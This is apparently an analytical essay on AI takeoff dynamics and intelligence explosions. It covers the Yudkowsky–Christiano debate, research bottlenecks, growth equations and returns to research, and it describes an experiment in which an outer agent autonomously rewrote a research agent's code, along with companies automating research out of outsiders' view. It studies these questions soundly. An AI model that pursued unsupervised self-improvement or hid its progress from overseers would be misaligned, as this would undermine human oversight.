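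Lifland and colleagues considered different parameter values and changes to the model's structure, but reached no strong conclusion about why it had been so far off. One of their leading possible explanations involves coding by AI systems that are close to becoming an Automated Coder. This would fit the evidence that Anthropic's speed-up has come mostly from implementation. If this explanation is right, the error may have had more to do with the value of faster coding than with research taste.

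### How much can one estimate support?

The extrapolations mostly agree, but they are not independent. METR's estimate determines which simulations of the full model count. The automation levels come from Anthropic, and the labour forecast relies on self-reported productivity. Even the method based on uplift per ECI point needs an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research now. If Anthropic's recent progress were unusual for reasons unrelated to AI, several of the forecasts would all be too early.

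METR's range includes a much less surprising result. If Anthropic is improving its models 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounts for half of the increase, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.15, the low end of what Greenblatt had expected. If the pace is three times the old one and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the factor is 2.6. The figure of 1.7 falls between these cases. However, the AI Futures Project kept only the simulations that matched METR's central estimate, so the February date does not reflect the full range.

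Google DeepMind's steadier progress does not refute the 2027 forecast, because only one company needs to build SAR, but it makes the result rely more on Anthropic. The extrapolation in research taste depends less on what caused the acceleration, since it assumes only that the recent pace continues. It would still fail if that pace partly reflected a jump at Mythos, or if AI improved less at choosing research problems than on well-specified benchmarks.

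## Would progress jump when AI passes the best human, or only continue?

AI progress will probably speed up around the time AI passes the best human researchers, but a jump at that exact point is unlikely. Most of the changes that people expect to cause a jump begin before AI reaches that level and continue afterward. A jump is more plausible if AI stays stuck on one essential part of research for a long time and then suddenly masters it. Even a smooth rise could be fast enough to look like a jump to people outside the laboratory.

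### A threshold for self-improvement

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the case for an abrupt change with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced by splitting atoms. The physicists raised k by pulling out a control rod a little at a time. While k was below 1, the neutron level rose after each pull and then settled. One more pull took k to 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down.

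For AI, the equivalent of k is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If k is below 1, self-improvement slows to a stop. If it is slightly above 1, growth speeds up gradually, and if it is far above 1, there is an explosion. Yudkowsky expected the explosion. He argued that human ancestors had become much more intelligent without each step taking evolution longer than the last. An AI could also enlarge its own brain and rewrite the algorithms it runs on, which people never could.

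Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the opposing view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that has almost as large an effect on the world. He therefore predicted that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

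Christiano also argued that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that a reactor's neutron multiplication factor, k, can go from 0.999 to 1.001 in a very small step, with a huge effect on the outcome. A reactor that starts with a thousand neutrons would have almost none left after ten thousand generations if k is 0.999, and about 22 million if k is 1.001.

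But growth can still be slow past the threshold. Its speed depends on how far k rises above 1 and how long each generation takes. When k is 1.001, a thousand generations multiply the number of neutrons by only 2.7. In the Chicago reactor, the number doubled every two minutes because the reaction relied on a small share of neutrons that were released late. With the same k and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

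The level of the best human researcher has no special role in this mathematics. AI could pass the threshold while people still make the important decisions, or remain below it long after people have stopped taking part in the research.

Yudkowsky expected only about a month, or perhaps an hour, between mediocre and great self-improvement. By METR's estimate, AI had already been helping to speed up research at Anthropic for months by December 2026, although its research taste apparently still fell short of the best human researchers'. So far, this is closer to what Christiano described, but it does not settle what will happen if AI's research taste surpasses theirs.

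Christiano's view seems to have moved towards faster change, though not towards a jump. In what appears to be his comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he raises his probability of a fast takeoff, by the economic test, from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. Most of that probability is for cases close to the boundary between fast and slow. His probability of something more like teleportation had fallen below 10 percent.

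### Removing the last human bottleneck

Even if AI does nearly all the work, waiting for people to do their part can still slow a project down. Suppose a research project has ten one-day tasks that must happen in sequence, and AI makes some of them a hundred times faster.

| Tasks that AI makes 100 times faster | Days for the whole project | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 9.01 | 1.1 |
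| 5 | 5.05 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 1.09 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 100 |

Suppose a research project consists of ten tasks that take equal time and are done one after another. If AI makes nine of them 100 times faster, the whole project becomes about nine times as fast. Speeding up the tenth task by the same amount then increases the project's speed almost elevenfold, to 100 times the original. If the tenth task is deciding what to try next, research could speed up greatly when AI takes over that decision.

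The table shows a jump because it assumes that AI goes straight from not helping with the tenth task to making it 100 times as fast. The tenth task still matters most, but AI might speed it up in stages. If AI first made the task twice as fast by preparing options for a person to choose from, the project would be 17 times as fast as it was without AI. If the task became ten times as fast, the project would be 53 times as fast.

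A company also doesn't have to wait until AI matches its best people before letting it make the decisions. In the example, the company can finish about nine projects with human decisions, or a hundred with AI decisions, in the time one used to take. It therefore does better with AI decisions once the projects that AI directs are, on average, more than about 9 percent as valuable as those that humans direct. If the company switches at that point, both options are equally productive, so progress doesn't jump. Progress then speeds up as the AI's judgement improves, both before and after it passes the best human.

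This assumes that many poor projects can substitute for a few good ones. If chips are scarce, the company can't run a hundred projects, so it will keep its best people in charge until AI's judgement is nearly as good as theirs. Scarcity therefore moves the handover closer to the human level, but it also makes the gain at that point smaller, because faster decisions help less when every project has to wait for chips.

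A jump is most likely if AI remains unable to do the last task for years and then suddenly can. In the meantime, AI would keep getting faster at the other nine tasks with little effect on overall speed, and a single breakthrough on the last task would let those gains take effect all at once. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that going from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would need a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from much less data. They thought it more likely, at 55 percent, that AI would lack only the right training, which companies could add step by step. They gave the remaining 15 percent to there being no gap, since people are bad at predicting which skills will be hard for machines.

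In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson modelled automation as spreading gradually from one task to the next. He estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 percent of AI research and development to being able to do all of it, giving about a 10 percent chance of less than a year, 30 percent of less than three years and 70 percent of less than ten. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

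### Copying one researcher into a workforce of millions

A company can run many copies of an AI system, but it can't copy its best scientist. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimated that one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers once AI reached expert level. Leading companies now employ thousands.

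Chan and colleagues started with OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treated as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily capacity by 500,000 tokens gives 20 million researchers. They allowed for an error of about ten times in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million.

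The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including what it needs to serve customers. If only a tenth of that capacity were available and each AI researcher needed ten times as many tokens, the workforce would shrink to 200,000. That would still be far larger than the existing staff, but the AI researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments.

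This argument is a reason to think automated research could be fast, but not that it would jump when AI passes the best human researcher. Companies already run very large numbers of AI systems with slightly worse judgement, and this workforce gradually gets better, so it would not suddenly appear on the day AI passes the best researcher.

The level of the best human would matter more if numbers could not make up for quality. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and "the world". Kasparov won, even though four world-class players suggested moves for the other side and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. Chan and colleagues also point out that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. If so, the value of the AI workforce could rise very steeply as its judgement improves, but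 for the same reason it would keep rising as AI passed the best human.

Growth in total research effort can also speed up sharply while AI's contribution keeps growing at the same rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year, because each year models need a tenth as much compute to run and companies have 2.5 times as many chips for running them. The table applies this rate to the years around when AI and people contribute equally.

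| Time | Human effort | AI effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year before parity | 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One year after parity | 1 | 25 | 26 |

Total effort nearly doubles in the first year and grows 13-fold in the second. People who saw only the total might conclude that AI had suddenly changed. Parity here means that AI contributes as much as all human researchers together. AI could reach parity by running many copies before it had the best human's taste, or it could have better taste but run too few copies to reach parity. More effort also brings diminishing returns.

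### How quickly might AI cross the human range?

People usually judge intelligence on a scale from "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky argued that AI looks stuck as long as it is below the bottom of this scale, even though it had been moving steadily along a longer one that runs from a rock through a spider, a mouse and a chimpanzee to a human. If the human range is a short stretch of the longer scale, AI that improves at a constant speed will seem hopeless for decades and then quickly pass everyone.

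In the AI Futures Model, the best researcher in a thousand has research taste about 1.9 doublings above the median. By a rough calculation, AI would cross that gap in experimental taste in about six months at TasteVal's recent rate of one doubling every 3 months, or in more than two years at the slower rate before December 2025.

The size of the gap between researchers is uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that in some fields exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers, measured mainly by citations. AI would take almost two years to cross a 200-fold gap, even at the recent rate. Citations probably exaggerate differences in taste, because well-known researchers attract more attention and better colleagues. But they still give reason to doubt that the gap is narrow in every kind of research.

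Yudkowsky also argued that a small change in design can have an enormous effect, because chimpanzees have nearly all the same brain machinery as humans but much less than a tenth of the effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so the usefulness of AI should increase more gradually.

Yudkowsky answered that the human case still shows that such changes in design are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. That is a good reason not to rule out a jump, but it doesn't show that one would happen when AI passes the best researcher. The change from chimpanzee to human made intelligence much more general. The difference between a good researcher and the best one is much smaller, and both have the same kind of brain.

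### What the best people and weaker AI have already done

Laboratories already have their best people make the most important decisions, so an AI that only equals those people can make the same decisions sooner but not better. It can also apply the same judgement to the many small choices that senior researchers have no time for. The main direction of research improves only as AI moves further past the best researchers.

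Weaker AI systems will also have made many of the easier improvements by then, such as better combinations of known methods. A system with the best human's taste will therefore start with harder problems than it would in a laboratory that had never used AI.

Yudkowsky doubted that an invention usually delivers much of its benefit before it is finished. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Weaker AI systems may likewise make no progress on the most valuable discoveries. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, a new generation of AI brings a burst of progress whenever it can reach higher apples. But the greatest height a human can reach has no special significance in the model. If AI improves in small steps, it reaches a few more apples each time.

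### How rare were jumps in other technologies?

The research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured how many years ahead of the earlier trend each advance came. If a quantity had been growing by two units a year and then grew by 200 units in five years, it had made a hundred years' progress in five, so the jump was worth 95 years.

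Of 38 trends, 12 (32 percent) had at least one jump that clearly broke with the past and amounted to more than a hundred years' worth of progress. Ten events caused all these jumps. The researchers had chosen technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so they treated the 32 percent as a loose upper bound. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years of data.

Some of these jumps happened because steady progress reached a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the speed and range of aeroplanes improved gradually for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't yet fly far enough. Then, in 1919, a non-stop flight crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest passenger ship. Nuclear weapons had a threshold too, since a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, but they also relied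 on a new physical phenomenon and a huge investment.

AI research would have a similar threshold if a project could not run at all without human judgement. But while an aeroplane that can fly only nine-tenths of the way across the ocean is useless for the crossing, an AI with nine-tenths of the best researcher's taste is already very useful, especially if a person can correct its worst mistakes. Research progress is therefore less likely to jump than the Atlantic record, unless AI completely lacks one essential skill.

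Other events changed the pace of progress more than they caused a jump. Grace considers high-temperature superconductors a striking example. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are cold enough. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had risen slowly for decades. After scientists discovered a new family of materials in 1986, the record rose from about 30 to 125 degrees above absolute zero within two years. Progress in AI research could speed up like this if AI opened up a new kind of research.

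The survey is weaker evidence about small jumps in a fast-moving field. It counted an advance as a jump only if the advance was worth at least ten years of earlier progress. At TasteVal's recent rate of one doubling every three months, ten years would be forty doublings, or about a trillionfold improvement. An advance worth one year would multiply the score by 16 but would not count as a jump. So a jump like the one from nuclear weapons seems unlikely for AI, but the survey can't rule out a smaller one that would still change the world.

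### Chess, Go and mathematics

In chess, progress continued as programs passed the best humans. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and programs on ordinary computers overtook the leading players over about the next decade. AI Impacts examined the ratings of the best ordinary programs from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump of more than ten years' progress.

Match results changed much more suddenly than ability. In the Elo rating system, a program rated 200 points below the champion scores about 24 percent against the champion, and one rated 200 points above scores about 76 percent. A program whose rating rose by a steady 50 points a year would go from losing badly to winning easily in eight years. Newspapers would report the year it first won a match, even though its rating rose by the same 50 points that year as in any other.

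In Go, by contrast, progress sped up close to the human level. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016, when earlier programs had reached only the level of strong amateurs. Yudkowsky argues that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it added very little to earlier AI technology. The faster progress came from AlphaGo's methods and the resources DeepMind put into them, not from passing the best human.

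AI has improved even faster at mathematics. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best AI score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI, was about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version.

Percentages make this look more abrupt than it may have been. A model that scores 5 percent solves one problem for every 19 it fails, while one that scores 97.6 percent solves about 41 for every one it fails. The ratio of successes to failures rose about 770-fold. At a constant rate, it would have doubled every six weeks, and the scores at equal intervals would have been 5, 22, 59, 89 and 97.6 percent. A graph of these scores would show a leap in the middle and then a plateau, even though the ratio grew steadily.

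A perfect score on FrontierMath could not show that AI had passed every mathematician, because its problems had known answers, but solving famous open problems could. Mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December.

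Measured by the number of famous problems solved, AI progress in mathematics looks like a jump from almost nothing, much like the record for crossing the Atlantic. A proof is either complete or not, so steady improvement may produce no visible result for years and then several within weeks. This fits the idea that the world noticed when AI passed the best humans, but no continuous measure of mathematical ability extends far enough to show whether progress also sped up at that point.

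None of these cases fully tests the argument about research taste, because an AI with better research taste can help build its successor, while a better chess program does not design the next one. The closest evidence is from TasteVal, where progress sped up while the best model was still well below the experts.

### How steady progress can look like a jump from outside

Companies use their newest AI systems internally before they release them. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside knowing. Suppose its AI doubles some measure of ability every three months, but the company releases nothing for a year. Customers would then see a sixteenfold improvement in one day, even though people inside the company had seen four doublings at the usual pace.

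Secrecy can also make a small lead more important. Yudkowsky described a leading project that is only seven days ahead of its nearest competitor when the leader's AI begins to improve very quickly. The project keeps its methods secret, and by the time the competitor reaches the same starting point, the leader's AI is far more powerful. The leader's capability curve could be continuous throughout, even though the balance between the two projects changed within a week.

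A smooth curve is easier to find afterwards, when people know what to measure. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes this as one of Yudkowsky's main objections to arguments for gradual change. Regular scores from unreleased models would let outsiders check whether a sudden public advance was also sudden inside the company. Some companies voluntarily publish measures of how AI contributes to their research, but Chan and colleagues found the reporting incomplete and uneven. They recommend that governments consider requiring standard reports, including on the pace of progress and AI's share of research contributions.

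## When does AI-driven research speed itself up, and when does it fade?

Once AI does the research, better AI adds research effort, but each new improvement takes more effort to find than the last. If effort grows faster than difficulty, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before. If difficulty grows faster, progress slows down, even when the research no longer waits for people. Rough estimates from 2026 suggest that this feedback loop was still too weak to sustain itself, but that full automation could make it just strong enough.

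### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the standard equation for this contest in 1995, to describe how research raises productivity in a whole economy:

Ȧ = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

For AI, A is software efficiency and Ȧ is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. Some of them duplicate one another's work, so λ is usually below 1. If λ is 0.6, doubling the workforce makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

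The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, as in the AI Futures Model. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort.

For most of history, extra researchers could come only from a growing population. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study of the mathematics of self-improving AI, cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the last million years, growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the number of people. This fits a loop in which better technology supports more people, and more people have more ideas.

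With AI, the loop could be much shorter. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. When C is the computing power available to run them, the workforce is L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation and dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

Ȧ/A = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

If the company adds no chips, A is the only term on the right-hand side that changes. As software improves, growth gets faster if λ is larger than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and fades if λ is smaller. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

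The table uses λ = 0.6 and assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Researchers | β | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, on a fixed number of chips | 0.5 | 0.93 | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| AI, on a fixed number of chips | 0.7 | 1.07 | 22 months | 14 years |
| A fixed number of people | 0.5 | 1.41 | 23 years | 75 years |
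| A fixed number of people | 0.7 | 1.62 | 79 years | 203 years |

The two AI cases lie on opposite sides of the threshold, yet after three doublings they are only about five months apart. Both are far faster than a fixed human workforce. So a loop that fades can still produce a thousandfold improvement, and a loop just past the threshold is not yet an explosion in the ordinary sense.

This version of the equation accounts for growth in the number of AI researchers but not in their intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because a company could also use its AI to make the next system more intelligent. In the AI Futures Model, better taste takes the place of greater numbers, and a taste-only singularity occurs when improvements in taste outweigh β, as growth in numbers must here.

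### Estimates from past software progress

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier to estimate. If software efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. The ratio λ/β then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. A ratio above 1 means an automated loop would accelerate.

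Many economists and forecasters call this ratio r, or the returns to research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both have a threshold of 1, but with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. The ratio also doesn't determine how quickly progress accelerates. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25 it would still be 1.2, but each doubling would be only about 3 percent shorter than the last, compared with 7 percent in the first example.

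Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this question in a 2025 Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Cunningham and colleagues list it among the studies that find, based on past software progress, that better algorithms alone do not speed up research enough to keep progress accelerating. Any self-sustaining acceleration has to come from an additional loop, such as AI doing the research.

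Ho and Whitfill (2025) showed in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that estimates of this kind are fragile. They first measured research effort by the number of published papers, as earlier work had. Their central estimates of the ratio were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the uncertainty was very large, and the ranges included values on both sides of the threshold.

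They then tried a measure based on OpenAI's spending and staff from late 2022. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the compute needed to train a model of a given ability fell about threefold a year. Counting compute as two-thirds of research input and labour as one-third, inputs doubled about 1.66 times a year and software efficiency about 1.59 times. The ratio of efficiency doublings to input doublings is about 0.96, just below the threshold.

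Both measures leave out important research. Residual connections, which many language models use, draw heavily on work in computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the effort behind them. A measure based on OpenAI's staff and chips misses the academic research that the company builds on. Ho and Whitfill think academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies. If so, the true returns are higher than measured.

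The evidence on output is no better, because they had only an average growth rate for software efficiency. They had to assume that this rate had been constant, although reasoning models may have raised it. They would also be less confident that AI researchers could sustain the gains if most of them came from better data.

Even with perfect data, applying Jones's equation to AI research would be a large extrapolation. Jones designed it for economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, but an automated laboratory might multiply its workforce by orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation doesn't limit how much work can happen at once, so in it an infinite workforce would produce infinite progress immediately. But real researchers have to wait for experiments, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

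Ho and Whitfill also point out that the usual ratio assumes research effort grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. If experiment compute matters as much as they estimate and stays fixed, only labour grows, which is a third of the input, and the effective returns fall by a factor of three. That would put all their central estimates below 1. They propose measuring the effect of compute directly, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover.

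### How much must each step in ability add?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues combined people, AI researchers and experiment compute into one quantity, research effort. They then traced a gain in software efficiency through one cycle of feedback, rather than estimating λ and β separately. More efficient software makes AI more capable, which adds research effort, which improves the software again. The loop sustains itself if the efficiency gain at the end of the cycle is proportionally larger than the gain that started it.

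They had estimates for two of the three steps. Software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year, so they estimated the returns to research at 1. Data on past models suggest that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and they assumed that better software has the same effect as more compute. Research effort must therefore double at least once every 4.5 points. A doubling is 0.693 in natural logarithms, so the threshold is 0.693 ÷ 4.5, or about 0.154 per ECI point.

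For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. On these figures, Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 percent more productive.

The step from ability to research effort is much harder to measure. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was not clear that AI made engineers any faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff said that AI had made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is one doubling every 8 points, or about 0.09 per point, well below 0.154.

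Even 0.09 is probably too high as an average for the period, because staff very likely overestimated their gains and labour is only one input to research. But the recent rate could be higher than the average. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent rate would be 0.17, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of each point to be rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

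The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how quickly software efficiency has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table shows the threshold recalculated for several of these estimates, still assuming that research inputs triple every year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Returns to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.18 |
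| 3-fold (the main estimate) | 1.00 | 0.154 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.13 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 0.07 |

In the last row, even 0.09 would be enough, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. The main estimate covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, while the tenfold estimate covers all the software. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If software progress has not sped up to match, the returns to research are lower and the threshold is higher.

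The calculation also leaves out money. More capable AI earns a company more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. With this loop included, progress can accelerate even if better software alone would not be enough, though Cunningham and colleagues expect the loop to work more slowly.

An acceleration might also be narrow, because the loop can continue as long as AI gets better at the skills that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think these skills could advance rapidly, along with mathematics and other work that is easy to check, while AI improves much more slowly at messier tasks. ECI might not capture this difference, because it is a single number.

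### Does better taste close the gap?

Cunningham and colleagues considered only one way that more capable AI could add research effort, by getting more work out of each unit of compute that runs AI researchers. They left research taste for future work. Jaffe and Sherburn added it using their TasteVal results, since better experimental taste also gets more out of each unit of compute spent on experiments.

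On TasteVal, experimental taste has recently doubled with every 4.6 ECI points, which is 0.693 ÷ 4.6, or 0.151 per point. That is almost exactly the threshold of 0.154, but only the part of the budget that goes to AI-directed experiments benefits from it. The rise in research effort per ECI point is

γ × (share spent on running AI researchers) + 0.151 × (share spent on AI-directed experiments)

Here γ (gamma) measures how much one ECI point improves an AI researcher, relative to the effect of running more copies. Cunningham and colleagues put it between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.2, an extra point has about the same effect as adding 20 percent more AI researchers.

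The table shows the sum for four ways of dividing a research budget. Spending on people adds nothing to it, because people don't improve when the AI does.

| AI researchers | Experiments | People | γ = 0.15 | γ = 0.225 | γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.151 | **0.158** | **0.166** |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.150 | **0.188** | **0.225** |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.150 |
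| 50% | 17% | 33% | 0.100 | 0.138 | **0.175** |

The figures in bold are above 0.154. In a fully automated laboratory, better experiments and better AI researchers together bring the sum almost to the threshold even at the lowest value of γ, so a somewhat higher γ is enough to reach it. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that the loop sustains itself for almost any split of the budget once γ is above about 0.21.

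If a third of the budget still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only when γ is in the upper half of its range. When experiments take more than about 30 percent of the budget, no value in the range is high enough. Leading companies probably spent more than that share on experiments recently. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model, and OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research compute for experiments in 2024.

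AI that can replace the best human researchers matters in this argument because, as long as a company needs people's judgement, part of its research effort does not improve with the AI. Once the company no longer needs that judgement, the same rate of improvement in AI may be enough to keep progress accelerating. The change would be gradual if the company replaced people gradually.

The acceleration might also be mild. In the fully automated case with an even split and γ = 0.225, effort rises about 22 percent faster than it needs to for doubling times to stay constant. If λ and β are both 0.5, so that the returns to research are 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 0.93 times as long as the last, as in the first row of the earlier table.

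The result is sensitive to TasteVal's recent trend. At the slow end of its 95 percent interval, where taste doubles every 8.8 points, experiments contribute 0.08 per point instead of 0.151, and the even split with γ = 0.225 falls just below the threshold. If the estimates of γ already include some of the benefit of experimental taste, the formula also counts that part twice.

### Is an improved system a better improver?

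A more direct test is to let an improved AI system make the next improvement and see whether it does better than the system that produced it. Weco AI, a company that builds AI research agents, tried this with a system called AIDE². The technology newsletter The Innermost Loop covered the first results in *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026), and Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues published the details in September in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026).

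In AIDE², an inner agent works on research tasks with a measurable goal, such as training a model to score well on a dataset. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code, tests the new version on the same tasks with the same budget, and keeps it only if its solutions score higher on hidden data. The rewrites change only the code that controls what the inner agent tries next, what it remembers and how it checks its work. The language models stay the same.

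In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two other complete runs kept only two and four rewrites. The best agent from the main run also matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks not used to choose the rewrites, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the original tasks.

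Some of the changes affected how the agent chooses its next experiment. The original agent always built on its best solution so far. The final version divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites, and regularly moves its best solution to a different strategy in case the current one has stalled. It also works from short summaries instead of its full history, which made its prompts about fifty times shorter on two of the benchmarks.

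These results show that an AI system can improve a research agent, but they don't show that each improvement speeds up the next. Throughout the main run, the outer agent that Weco's engineers had built did all the rewriting, and the improved versions never took its place.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They took the version that the main run had accepted at step 47 and tried to improve it further in six runs of 50 steps each. That version itself served as the outer agent in three of the runs, and the human-built agent did in the other three.

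The runs led by the improved agent ended with an average score of 0.780, and those led by the human-built agent with 0.782. The improved agent's average neared its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent's, which might mean it made improvements faster. But scores varied so much between runs that Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive. They saw no obvious sign that the improved agent was worse at the job.

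The main run had also ended at 0.778, after a similar total number of steps. Such close scores are consistent with a limit on how far improved code can raise the performance of an unchanged language model, but there are too few runs to establish one. A company that also trained new models would have far more to improve, but each round would take longer and cost more to test. Even for AIDE², Srikanth and colleagues judged that the extra runs needed for a clear answer would be too expensive.

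## How steep could the curve become?

In many models of self-improving AI, capability reaches infinity at a finite date, partly because the models assume that every improvement takes effect immediately. A real company needs time to turn an improvement into a better AI system. If that delay can't shrink below some fixed length, capability stays finite, although it could still rise a thousandfold in a year.

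### Fast growth with and without a singularity

The usual equation makes the speed of progress proportional to a power of ability:

Ȧ = k·A^r

A is AI ability or software efficiency, and k sets the overall speed. Jones's equation takes this form when AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is even slightly above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date. If r is 1.1 and the first doubling takes a year, that date is about 15 years away.

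With this equation, all super-exponential growth is singular. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that other equations behave differently. If f(A) is the speed of progress at ability A, a small gain dA takes dA ÷ f(A). Adding up these times gives the date at which ability becomes infinite:

t* = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from the starting level to infinity

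Growth is singular if this total is finite. When f(A) is proportional to A log A, the total is infinite, so ability is finite at every date. Growth is still super-exponential, because the percentage growth rate rises with log A.

The table compares three curves that start at 10 and at first grow at the same rate, fast enough to double in a year.

| Years | Speed proportional to A | Speed proportional to A log A | Speed proportional to A^1.1 |
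|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22 | 21 |
| 5 | 320 | 32,000 | 700 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2 × 10^20 | 1.4 million |
| 15 | 330,000 | 3 × 10^91 | infinite since year 14.4 |

The A log A curve never becomes infinite, but it is far ahead of the curve with a singularity for most of the fourteen years. Knowing that an equation has a singularity is therefore little help in predicting how fast progress will be before it.

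Ord gives an example of how AI research might follow the A log A equation. A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as the total grows because they learn from one another. If this benefit rises with the logarithm of A, progress is proportional to A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil also preferred this equation because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But the equation describes a narrow case, and Ord notes that it could easily stop holding if researchers duplicate work or ideas become scarcer. The time each round of improvement takes is a stronger reason to doubt singular growth.

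### How quickly can the loop repeat?

After an AI system finds an improvement, the company has to build it into a successor before that successor can look for the next one. The generation time is how long one round of this loop takes. Ord compares the process to a microphone that picks up its own speaker. If the microphone and speaker are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which people often hear as a continuous rise. In AI research, a step might take months.

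Let T_n be the time the nth loop takes and A_n the ability after it. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

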